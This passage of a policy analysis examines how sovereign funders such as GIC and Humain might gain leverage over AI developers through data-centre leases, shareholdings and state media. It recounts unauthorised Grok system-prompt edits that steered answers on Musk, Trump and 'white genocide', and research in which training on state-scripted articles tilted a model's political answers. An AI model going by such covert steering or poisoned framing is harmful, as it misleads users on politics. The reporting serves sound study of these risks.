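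The lenders have a mortgage on the site and a claim on the rent. If the landlord falls behind on the loan, they can collect the rent directly, or take over the building and sell it. They usually promise not to evict a paying tenant, and they forbid the landlord to end or rewrite the lease without their consent. GIC would probably need the agreement of Macquarie's funds and the lenders to evict Anthropic over Claude's answers, and both would rather Anthropic kept paying rent.

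A landlord can't normally end a long lease early unless the tenant defaults or something destroys the building. It can refuse the tenant or set new terms when the lease expires or the tenant wants another building. Theseus has promised "long-term" agreements, but their length and exit terms are unknown. If they resemble the Texas and Kentucky leases, Anthropic could stay for two decades by paying its rent, regardless of what Claude tells people about Singapore.

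Because Theseus will also operate the buildings, its staff could in practice switch off the power. That would breach any normal lease, and Anthropic could ask an American court to order them to restore it.

### A calculation of leverage

Suppose a landlord ignores all this and, without notice, cuts off its tenant, an imaginary developer with 10 GW of compute.

Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. Forlini calculated that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. On those figures, a gigawatt brings in about $18 billion of sales a year, and the whole developer earns $180 billion. Building rent for the same gigawatt is about $2.4 billion.

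If the fund houses a share *s* of the developer's compute, replacement takes *T* months and the landlord gives *n* months' notice, the developer loses *s* × (*T* − *n*)/12 of a year's sales. It loses nothing if the notice is at least as long as the replacement time. With no notice, and with assumed times for replacing the capacity and finding a new tenant, the results are:

| Case | Share of compute | Months to replace | Developer's lost sales | Months the building is idle | Landlord's lost rent |
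|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small share | 3% (300 MW) | 6 | $2.7bn | 12 | $0.7bn |
| Large share | 20% (2 GW) | 12 | $36bn | 12 | $4.8bn |
| Large share in a chip shortage | 20% | 18 | $54bn | 18 | $7.2bn |
| The same, on the funder's own soil | 20% | 24 | $72bn | 36 | $14bn |

The developer loses more dollars than the landlord in every row, because each dollar of building rent supports more than seven dollars of sales. The figures overstate the developer's loss when the share is small, because it would switch off its least valuable work first.

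But the developer must also weigh the lost sales against the cost of giving in. Suppose the fund wants the global model to flatter its government, and doing so would drive away 2% of the developer's customers. Giving in would cost $3.6 billion a year, so within a year it would cost more than the small landlord's threat. Over five years it would cost $18 billion, only half of what the developer stands to lose in the second row. If replacement takes a year, the five-year cost of giving in equals the lost sales when the fund houses about a tenth of the developer's compute. The true threshold is higher, because giving in would teach other landlords that threats work.

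In theory, even the small landlord could pressure the developer into making a localised version of its model, which would barely reduce sales elsewhere, but it would be easier to ask for one as a customer.

The small landlord's threat to evict isn't very credible either. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a building and power supply for 300 MW of computing equipment would cost about $4.7 billion. If the owners borrowed $3.5 billion of that at 6%, they would owe $210 million a year in interest while the building stood empty. They would have to pay it from other funds or lose the site and the $1.2 billion they had invested. GIC could afford this, but another AI developer would hesitate to sign a 20-year lease with a landlord who had evicted a tenant over how its model behaved.

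Six months is also a cautious estimate for replacing 300 MW. In May 2026 Anthropic was badly short of compute. It had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at a rate of eightyfold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX agreed to supply more than 300 MW within the month. Getting compute this quickly is expensive. Rijo reports that $5 billion of short-term compute helped turn Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. It also requires a supplier with spare machines, and Anthropic normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months ahead.

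In a chip shortage nobody has machines to spare, so the third row assumes a longer wait. A landlord who owns only the building would also struggle to find a new tenant, because few potential tenants have chips to put in it. If the landlord owned the chips as well, it might find one in three months. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, it would lose about $4 billion on the 2 GW, while the developer would still have to wait.

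The last row assumes that the host state won't let the chips leave, so the developer has to replace them too. The building then stays empty for three years because American companies avoid the country and the US government withholds licences for new chips. A host state can also take milder steps, such as delaying a permit or rationing electricity. These do it almost no harm, and it can describe them as routine administration.

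Singapore gets none of these powers from a site in the United States, where American authorities and utilities control the permits and the grid. Theseus could later build elsewhere, since the press release calls the United States its "initial focus". According to USSC, a research centre in Sydney, Anthropic has been interested in up to 5 GW in New South Wales, but Australia would be the host there. Singapore has very little spare land for a gigawatt campus, so GIC, unlike G42 in Abu Dhabi, will probably remain a landlord without becoming part of a host state.

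### Where Theseus fits in Anthropic's commitments

22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates from announced deals that Anthropic's compute will grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. One gigawatt from Theseus would then be about 3% of the total, as in the first row. To reach 20%, Theseus would have to build 6 GW, which might cost $80 billion to $95 billion, excluding chips. GIC and Macquarie could raise that much over several years, but nothing they have announced suggests they plan to.

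Renting a gigawatt from Theseus at the Texas and Kentucky price would cost Anthropic $48 billion over 20 years, or $2.4 billion a year. The total is about 5% of the $900.9 billion of obligations in Anthropic's amended prospectus. The rent would be a smaller share of near-term obligations, since $451.6 billion of the total is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes, which is more than $100 billion a year.

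By 30 June, six weeks before it announced Theseus, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's totals overlap, so they can't be added together, but they leave little doubt that Anthropic has many other landlords and suppliers.

Anthropic may still have little spare capacity when its business is doing well. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can pay its bills if demand disappoints. If demand is strong, Anthropic will run short of compute, and each landlord will have more leverage than its share of the compute suggests.

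### Google, Amazon, Broadcom and SpaceX

Anthropic depends far more on American companies than on GIC. The table shows how much it has committed to each of them, and one year of each contract as a share of the supplier's revenue. The commitments to Google and Amazon come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Broadcom's from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), and SpaceX's from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the revenue shares in *Adding it Up*.

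| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties to Anthropic | Yearly value as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | Shareholder, source of finance, sales channel, rival | 4% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | Shareholder, source of finance, sales channel, rival | 1.5% |
| Broadcom | $161.2bn of equipment leases | Lender | 39% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn, if neither side cancels | Rival | 63% |
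| Theseus | Not disclosed | GIC is a shareholder | Probably most of it |

Theseus exists to collect Anthropic's rent, whereas Google and Amazon could manage without Anthropic's payments for compute. Google and Amazon also help to sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, which together with Microsoft's brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company in a dispute with Anthropic could therefore hurt its sales as well as its supply of compute, while Theseus could hurt only the supply.

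Google and Amazon also attach conditions to their funding. Zinner explains that Google can defer some of its promised funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and that Amazon releases its money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. These conditions are commercial, but they give both companies regular occasions to tell Anthropic what they want. Forlini reports that the prospectus includes a warning that the cloud companies could put their own need for compute first and learn from what they see of Anthropic's business.

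Anthropic has some protection. It built software that moves work between four families of chips and several clouds, so no single supplier can stop Claude. Amazon also has a lot to lose as an investor. At the end of September, it valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and lends it the money to pay for them. The loans can reach $42 billion at 9% interest, or 13% for loans made while Anthropic is in breach (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). According to the prospectus, this creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Broadcom can make a breach expensive for Anthropic, but it gets so much of its revenue from Anthropic that ending the relationship would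 hurt it badly too.

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the supply and finance contracts it published with its prospectus, including prices and the revenue targets. The rules let it withhold confidential information only if the information isn't material, meaning important to investors. Its lawyers could hardly have treated a supplier's right to change Claude as immaterial, so the hidden text probably doesn't contain one. This is less reassuring about GIC, because Rijo's list of the published contracts does not include a Theseus lease.

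SpaceX has come closest to claiming a say over Claude. In posts quoted by Willison, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they ensure that Claude is "good for humanity", was impressed, and was then willing to lease them the Colossus 1 data centre. He added that SpaceX reserves the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) notes that the press release contained no such condition and that it's unclear whether the contract does.

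SpaceX may not need the condition. Zinner reports that its 90-day right to cancel starts when fixed periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could then withdraw capacity without showing that Claude had harmed anyone. Anthropic expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month by the end of 2026, or $37 billion a year. If replacing that capacity took 12 months, three months' notice would leave Anthropic without it for nine months. SpaceX would lose most of its present revenue by cancelling unless it found another tenant, but it might well want the machines for its own models. The short commitment lets SpaceX reclaim the compute if training its Grok models requires more, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

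Anthropic accepted these terms from a competitor when it was desperate for compute. A landlord has the most leverage when a tenant urgently needs space and hasn't yet signed, and a state fund that could offer 300 MW within a month would have had the same leverage. GIC is offering buildings that don't exist yet, so Anthropic has time to go elsewhere if it dislikes the terms.

### What the calculation leaves out

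The calculation treats GIC only as a landlord, but GIC also co-led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. As a shareholder, it would lose money if closing a site hurt Anthropic's business, which makes an open threat even less likely. As a possible investor in the next round, it also has soft power that it could use without breaking a contract or leaving a building empty.

Goodwill builds influence more slowly. Theseus requires the partners to choose sites and plan buildings together, so their staff will probably spend years solving problems for one another. If a GIC executive then remarked that Claude was unfair about Singapore's use of the death penalty, somebody at Anthropic would probably look into it. That might be harmless, and Claude might really have been unfair. But a human-rights group that complained Claude was too favourable to Singapore would be less likely to have a friend at the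 company.

Anticipation can have an effect without any remark from GIC. Suppose an Anthropic employee is preparing training examples on libel suits against opposition politicians in Singapore, in the same week that colleagues hope to close a deal for a new site. The employee may choose the blander of two accurate answers to avoid trouble, even though GIC has asked for nothing and might never learn of the choice. The formula can't account for this, because the employee is reacting to the relationship rather than to a threat. The effect could be as strong with a 3% landlord as with a 20% one, and stronger still with Amazon or Google.

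## Humain in Saudi Arabia: a shareholder in xAI with a model of its own

Humain, a Saudi state company, has invested $3 billion in xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and agreed to build a data centre with xAI in Saudi Arabia. GIC similarly invests in Anthropic and plans to build for it, but unlike GIC, Humain also trains its own model, an Arabic one called ALLaM. If the Saudi government wants a chatbot that reflects its views, it can ask xAI to provide one or have Humain train one.

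### Owners and financing

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 and owns 51% of it. Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, owns the rest. Aramco will contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and AI assets, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026).

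Humain wants 3 GW of data centres by 2030. At the American prices Van Nieuwerburgh gives, that would cost more than $120 billion, and Aramco's cash would cover about 2%. The rest has to come from lenders, new investors or tenants who bring their own chips. Hancock reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) that Humain was preparing to sell shares to the public and raise billions more, but might struggle to find customers. As of September, Humain had not set a timetable or size for the share sale, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

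Another state body, the National Infrastructure Fund, agreed in November to lend Humain up to $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) covered the signing). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. At American prices, computing equipment for 25 MW costs around $840 million, so the chip loan would cover about a third.

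Humain will therefore have a large power connection, which is hard for a tenant to find elsewhere, well before it has the chips to use it. Like G42, it needs American permission to get those chips. If Humain is short of customers, it will be in a weak position to make demands about how a tenant's model behaves.

### What Humain has agreed with xAI

Humain and xAI announced their partnership in November 2025 at a US-Saudi investment forum. They committed to develop more than 500 MW of capacity in the kingdom and to deploy Grok there. Humain then bought its shares in xAI's last funding round before SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, took over xAI in early February 2026. Those shares became SpaceX shares.

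Humain announced that it had become a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI. SpaceX then took over xAI. The deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so Humain's stake fell from a little over 1% of xAI to about 0.25% of the combined company.

Humain's projects are at very different stages:

| Project | Stage |
|---|---|
| $3 billion investment in xAI | Complete; Humain received SpaceX shares in exchange |
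| Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain | Complete |
| Loans of up to $667 million | Signed in November 2026 |
| More than 500 MW with xAI | Joint commitment from November 2025; Humain's announcement gives no site, cost or opening date |
| Grok in Saudi Arabia | Joint commitment from November 2025; Humain's announcement gives no terms |
| 84 MW of Nvidia computing | Announced in October 2026 |
| 3 GW by 2030 | Target |

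Of the 84 MW, 50 MW is for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. The customer could be xAI or another company.

Humain's announcement mentions no board seat, veto or right to be consulted about Grok, though an unpublished agreement could contain one. Any clause on Grok's behaviour would most likely be attached to the promise to deploy Grok in the kingdom, which w.media's *HUMAIN invests US$ 3 billion in xAI ahead of SpaceX acquisition* (2026) also reports. That promise is vague, and might mean running the ordinary Grok on Saudi machines or selling it to ministries that write their own system prompts.

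Humain has little leverage over SpaceX, xAI's parent company. SpaceX expects soon to collect more rent from Anthropic in a month than Humain has invested in total. It rents out so much computing capacity that it doesn't urgently need 500 MW in Saudi Arabia, though it might like to have that for users in the region. Humain would have to rely mostly on Musk's goodwill for any influence.

### How quickly Grok's character can change

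Goodwill may bring more influence at xAI than at OpenAI or Anthropic, because three episodes in 2025 showed that a few people could change what Grok told the public.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without approval, and xAI removed the line.

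On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that somebody had altered the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process. It published Grok's system prompts and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's admission as an example of a developer's intervention steering a chatbot towards a political topic.

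xAI itself made the July change, instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company apologised and said the cause was an update to the code and instructions around the model, not the underlying model. The update had been live for 16 hours.

None of these changes required new training. Each took effect worldwide at once, and xAI's management says it hadn't agreed to two of them. A funder that wanted to change Grok might therefore need to persuade only Musk or one person with access to the prompt. At OpenAI, by contrast, several departments approve changes to the Model Spec, and the models take months to reflect them.

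But the next edit can easily remove a change made this way. People noticed all three episodes quickly, partly because the results were so crude. An instruction to mention Saudi Arabia's economic reforms before its executions would attract much less attention. Anyone can check the published prompts for such a line, provided xAI publishes every instruction it uses, including those for a Saudi service.

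There is no public evidence that Humain has asked for anything of the kind.

### ALLaM and Humain Chat

Humain can change its own model, ALLaM, without another company's cooperation. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, developed the first versions. It trained the small, publicly released preview model first on about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. So even this national model got much of its knowledge from English text, most of which the Saudi state had no part in writing.

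Humain Chat, the public chatbot built on ALLaM, appeared in August 2025. Humain promotes it as fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage as well as in Arabic. That description could mean that the model knows classical poetry and the rules of fasting, or that it won't discuss the royal family.

Some evidence about ALLaM's answers comes from the Jais Team's *Jais 2* (2026), a technical report on a rival Emirati model built by a state university in Abu Dhabi, G42's subsidiary Inception and the American chip company Cerebras. The developers tested the ALLaM preview and many other open models on about 5,800 Arabic prompts, roughly 3,100 of them on regional matters such as governance, repression and human rights. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each answer was "safe", once from a governmental perspective and once from an oppositional one.

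| Model | Country | Safe, governmental view | Safe, oppositional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | Qatar | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| ALLaM 7B preview | Saudi Arabia | 93.9% | 96.0% |
| Jais 2 70B | UAE | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | China | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | United States | 65.6% | 91.2% |

An answer scores well as "safe" if the model refuses the question, or if it stays politically correct and attacks nobody. For regional disputes, the judge also checks whether the answer manages to "confirm the country's narrative and affirm its sovereign rights and historical claims". A model can therefore score well on these questions by taking the government's side.

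ALLaM's score of 93.9% suggests that it rarely says anything a government would find offensive, but doesn't show how often the model refused, evaded or agreed. The score also isn't good evidence of Saudi censorship, because Llama, an American model, scored almost the same. The preview tested is much smaller than the version of ALLaM that Humain's chatbot used at launch.

### What a state gets when it owns the developer

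The Jais team published its training method in more detail, and the method shows how an owner can shape a model's answers. After the general stage of training, the team generated 116,000 question-and-answer pairs to teach Jais 2 how to handle sensitive subjects. About 66,000 were on regional matters, which the team divided into 25 types, including electoral corruption, megaprojects, repression and migrant labour. It made the questions accusatory and the answers calm to teach the model to respond safely to hostile users.

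Each type had its own written guidelines. Answers about sovereignty disputes should avoid political bias but also fairly represent "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". Answers about social inequality should mention relevant government programmes, acknowledge obstacles such as history and geography, and note the risk of disunity. They should also support the views of marginalised groups if the data back up those views. The model must refuse to answer if it can't follow the guidelines.

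Much of this is reasonable advice for any chatbot. But a user who asks why some people in a rich country are poor will tend to hear about the government's programmes and the difficult terrain, perhaps before any mention of who owns the oil. G42 could request this change of emphasis from OpenAI for its version of ChatGPT. With Jais, G42's subsidiary and its partners wrote the guidelines, generated the examples and adjusted the test they used to judge the result, without having to negotiate with anyone.

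The drawback is lower quality. On a standard test of school mathematics, the larger Jais 2 scored 86%, against 94% for Llama 3.3, an American open model of about the same size from 2024. Frontier models have since moved much further ahead. A similar gap between Humain's own chatbot and Grok probably explains why the company wants Grok in Saudi Arabia.

### How much models differ by country

If owners shape their models, models from different countries should describe politics differently. The largest comparison is *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), which asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported.

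The researchers made a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," rather than asking a model for its opinion. They then showed the answer to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also tagged each figure with causes he or she supported or opposed, and averaged the scores for each cause.

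Two of the models, an early version of G42's Jais and a Saudi company's Silma, came from the Gulf. The researchers' main axis runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and both models were at the conservative end. Their responses were less favourable than those of models from elsewhere to people known for supporting human rights, equality and minorities, and more favourable to people involved in corruption.

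Models from the same country also differed. An earlier version of the paper (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemini's answers favoured progressive figures, while Grok's were more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority. It placed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models closer to Grok than to Google's Gemini. The version of Grok tested was 1.5, released long before Humain's investment.

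The study can't determine why the models differ. The Arabic models may have learned their views from Arabic text without anyone at G42 or Silma choosing those views, and language and country are hard to separate.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to separate the stages of training. They tested seven small open models, each from a different company, after general training alone and again after post-training. They gave each model short stories about two countries and had it choose which had acted more justifiably. In one story, a military aircraft strays over a border and the other country shoots it down, killing the crew. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first name wouldn't be mistaken for a political view.

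Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction their maker's home country would suggest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China. But Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly pro-China, and random movements would produce a pattern this lopsided about one time in eight. The researchers also accept that the models may have had preferences before post-training that a forced choice didn't reveal.

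The Chinese companies may not have acted freely. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A state can therefore shape a domestic developer's models by law without owning the company. Saudi Arabia can use both law and ownership to shape Humain's models.

### What Grok said about the Gulf

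Neither Buyl and colleagues nor Bladon and Bent tested ALLaM, and Bladon and Bent tested no Gulf models. A study from Qatar University is relevant because it tested Grok on questions about the Gulf. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues, with three wordings of each question.

All nine models, including Grok-3-mini, answered that the Gulf monarchies treat workers unfairly and that the kafala system, which ties a migrant's right to stay to one employer, is abusive. All nine also rejected the blockade that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and two other countries imposed on Qatar in 2017. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, was the only one to side with Beijing on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. Grok-3-mini's positions were the most stable of the nine, changing on only five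 issues when the researchers rephrased questions, supplied counter-arguments or switched languages.

Gulf funds, including Qatar's and Abu Dhabi's, already owned shares in xAI when it released Grok-3-mini. Their investment evidently hadn't led the model to give a flattering answer about migrant workers. Humain invested after the release, so asking later versions the same questions would be a simple way to compare answers from before and after its investment.

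### Influence through state media

A government can also try to change what every developer's model learns by publishing large amounts of text. Waight and colleagues investigated this in six linked studies, five of them about China.

Researchers first collected articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, then searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other sites had copied the wording.

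Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from these articles when given the first half of each phrase, so their developers had very probably trained them on the articles.

To test cause and effect, the researchers then gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on scripted articles, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model retrained on 64,000 articles called China a democracy. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

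Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in Chinese and English, human judges who didn't know the original language of each answer found the Chinese one more favourable to Beijing 75% of the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free.

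This doesn't necessarily contradict Bladon and Bent, who found little national preference before post-training, because the two studies measured different things. A model may describe the Communist Party warmly in Chinese and still be even-handed when asked in English to pick a side in a border clash. Training text can tilt a model without anyone approving it, and the developer can then strengthen or reverse the tilt in post-training. A developer that doesn't check its model's political answers in Arabic may leave such a tilt in place without knowing it.

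For a government that already runs newspapers and broadcasters, this costs almost nothing extra. It also reaches developers that would refuse the government's investment. But a few thousand articles would have less effect on a frontier model than they had in the experiment, because they would be a tiny fraction of its training data. Llama 2 was trained on them all together at the end, and its earlier training data contained little Chinese.

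Arabic looks fairly exposed to state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched another large collection of web text for pages from state media. These pages made up 5.3% of the Arabic text, and 83% of them came from government-controlled outlets. In English, state media never exceeded about 0.6% of the text, but the controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share climbed steeply at the end because independent public broadcasters had begun to block the programs that collect training text, while controlled outlets still let them in.

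State media can also reach a model after training, when the model searches for documents before answering. Li and colleagues gave articles from state media to four older models and asked them which country owned various disputed territories. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model had been given, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

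Saudi Arabia would find it harder than China to exploit any of this. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where one state dominates a language, and Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries. Saudi Arabia is not among the top sixteen sources of state-media pages, either in English or in the other languages combined. Qatar is on both lists, largely because of Al Jazeera, which Saudi Arabia and its allies wanted shut down during their blockade of Qatar. A model trained on Arabic state media may therefore learn about Saudi Arabia from the kingdom's rivals.

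## Data centres in exchange for guaranteed access

Humain has agreed to deploy Grok in Saudi Arabia, but its announcement doesn't specify which version Saudi users will get, when they will get it, or how much they can use it. Several writers on AI policy want "middle powers" to bargain for such terms. These are states with wealth or industry but no frontier developer, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. A middle power would help American developers build large, secure data centres quickly, and in return the developers would promise its people and companies access to their best models.

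### Why the newest models may become scarce

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has worked out this bargain in the most detail. He starts from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that this first group included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic proposed to widen it, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of compute. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model.

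In *Cut Off*, published that month, Leicht expects later models to follow the same path. A developer that fears misuse will release a model first to customers it trusts. It will also worry about distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The simplest defence is to check customers more strictly. Once the US government controls who gets access, it may use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes.

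The need for compute adds to the problem. Software companies sell ordinary programs such as word processors to every country they can because an extra copy costs almost nothing. But each answer from a frontier model occupies expensive chips, so in a shortage a new customer in Belgium displaces one in Ohio. Models keep getting more efficient, but Leicht argues that this mostly makes last year's abilities cheap, while the best current model keeps getting more expensive to run. A middle power therefore can't rely on being a large and willing buyer to secure access.

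### What each side would give

Leicht wants US allies to offer cheap electricity, or just a guaranteed supply, in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, he suggested offering about a gigawatt, built within one to two years. He thinks a developer would probably accept "access parity" in return, meaning that if Anthropic, for example, sold its Fable 5 model to the American public, it would also sell it in the partner country. A big data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so speed is much of what the state can offer. Growing local opposition to data centres in the United States may also make developers want some of their computing elsewhere.

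He prefers a contract with a developer to one with the US government. Britain tried dealing with the US government through the Technology Prosperity Deal, which included data centres. By his account, American negotiators brought food-safety standards into the talks in December 2025, and OpenAI then backed out of its Stargate project in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

Two things are supposed to keep the developer to its word. If it breaks the promise, the host state withholds the electricity, and the company has paid for a data centre it can't run. If Washington tries to restrict access, the companies have a reason to lobby against the restriction, because complying would mean breaking their contracts and losing the sites.

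The more of a data centre a state funds, the weaker its threat to withhold electricity, because the state bears more of the loss itself. Leicht assumes that an American cloud company paid for the building. In Abu Dhabi, however, G42 is paying for the buildings and probably for some of the chips, so cutting the power would leave Emirati property idle. A country with spare electricity but no money might therefore have a stronger threat.

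Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, treats data centres as one of several things a middle power can offer. It argues that the state should also use AI widely, buy shares in developers once they are listed, and support American foreign policy, so that cutting off its access would hurt both the companies and Washington. It says the state should ask for equal commercial terms and comparable access for its armed forces, which is more than Leicht recommends.

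Forethought and Leicht differ most on what a middle power should do if America refuses. Forethought thinks the only real alternative is China, and that a middle power must be able to credibly threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment there. Forethought admits that politicians would not consider this today. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks America should remain the partner of choice, though he accepts that some countries will do well by playing America and China off against each other. His approach is safer for a country that relies on American troops, but it gives Washington less reason to keep its word.

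Chatham House, a London research institute, puts less emphasis on data centres. It describes four strategies, two of which involve a trade for access. A state can specialise in something the AI industry can't do without and exchange it for long-term use of advanced models. The Netherlands has such a specialisation in ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Or a state can align itself fully with one superpower, under an agreement that sets out access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them. The other two strategies are to pool resources with similar states, and to buy from several suppliers and arrange replacements in advance.

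The institute cites the UAE as its example of alignment from a position of strength, saying the country won substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the UAE couldn't ask for much, because persuading Washington to allow the chips was difficult enough. The published terms of Stargate UAE support his view, since they don't specify a model, date or quantity.

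### What an access commitment has to fix

An ordinary subscription gives a state few enforceable rights, because developers can change their prices, limits and range of models at any time. Leicht divides the danger into three levels: the supplier raises its prices, supplies less than the customer needs, or stops supplying altogether. A contract has to deal with each separately.

| Matter | Vague promise | Term a court could apply |
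|---|---|---|
| Models | Our leading models | Every model on general sale in the United States, with the same weights and usage limits |
| Timing | Early access | Within 14 days of the first American sale |
| Capacity | Priority treatment | A tenth of the site's computing, measured monthly |
| Price | Competitive rates | No more than American customers pay for the same volume |
| Users | The nation | Public bodies and companies registered in the state, with named exclusions |
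| Remedy | Talks in good faith | Refunds that grow each week, then a larger share of the site |

It is hard to specify which models a guarantee should cover. A contract that names Fable 5 will be out of date within months, and the term "frontier models" is open to dispute. Guaranteeing access to whatever models Americans can buy solves most of this, but leaves out models like Mythos that the developer never puts on general sale. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that, for those models, foreign companies and agencies would also have to meet security standards covering their links to China, probably set by the US government. A state might reasonably sign one agreement for its general market and another for its power grid and intelligence services.

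It is also easy to define capacity badly in the contract. Reserving a share of the site for the state protects it from being crowded out by other customers but does not guarantee how many answers it will get. A fixed volume of text would guarantee that, but the developer could then meet its obligation with a small, cheap model unless the contract also specifies the model's quality.

The freedom to switch suppliers does more than a price cap to keep prices down. Leicht recommends building government software so that one supplier's model can replace another's, and writing the same option into data-centre deals. A developer that pays for the site will probably resist letting a competitor's models run there.

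### A reserved tenth of a 500 MW site

Suppose a state hosts a 500 MW campus for an American developer and reserves a tenth of the computing capacity for its own ministries, hospitals and companies. Based on Van Nieuwerburgh's American figures, the campus would hold about 2,900 racks, so the state's share would be about 290 racks with 21,000 chips. The developer could otherwise sell that share for about $750 million a year, assuming annual sales of $18 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, as in the calculation for Theseus.

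The developer then launches a much better model in the United States and doesn't offer it to the host.

The reservation still guarantees 290 racks running the previous model. A hospital's records assistant keeps working and won't slow down when demand surges in California. But the chips can run only the weights that the developer loads onto them, so owning a tenth of the computing time doesn't provide access to the new model. If the new model eventually arrives and needs three times as much computing for each answer, the same racks will produce a third as many answers.

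If the contract also promises parity with the American market, the host may have a claim, depending on why the developer withheld the model. A developer that did so to save its chips for American customers has broken the contract. One that distrusts the site's security could serve the host's users from a data centre elsewhere, which satisfies a promise of access but not a promise that the model will run inside the country. OpenAI's customers in the UAE faced this problem in October with GPT-6.1 Terra. A developer that has withdrawn the model everywhere because of a safety problem has not broken the promise of parity.

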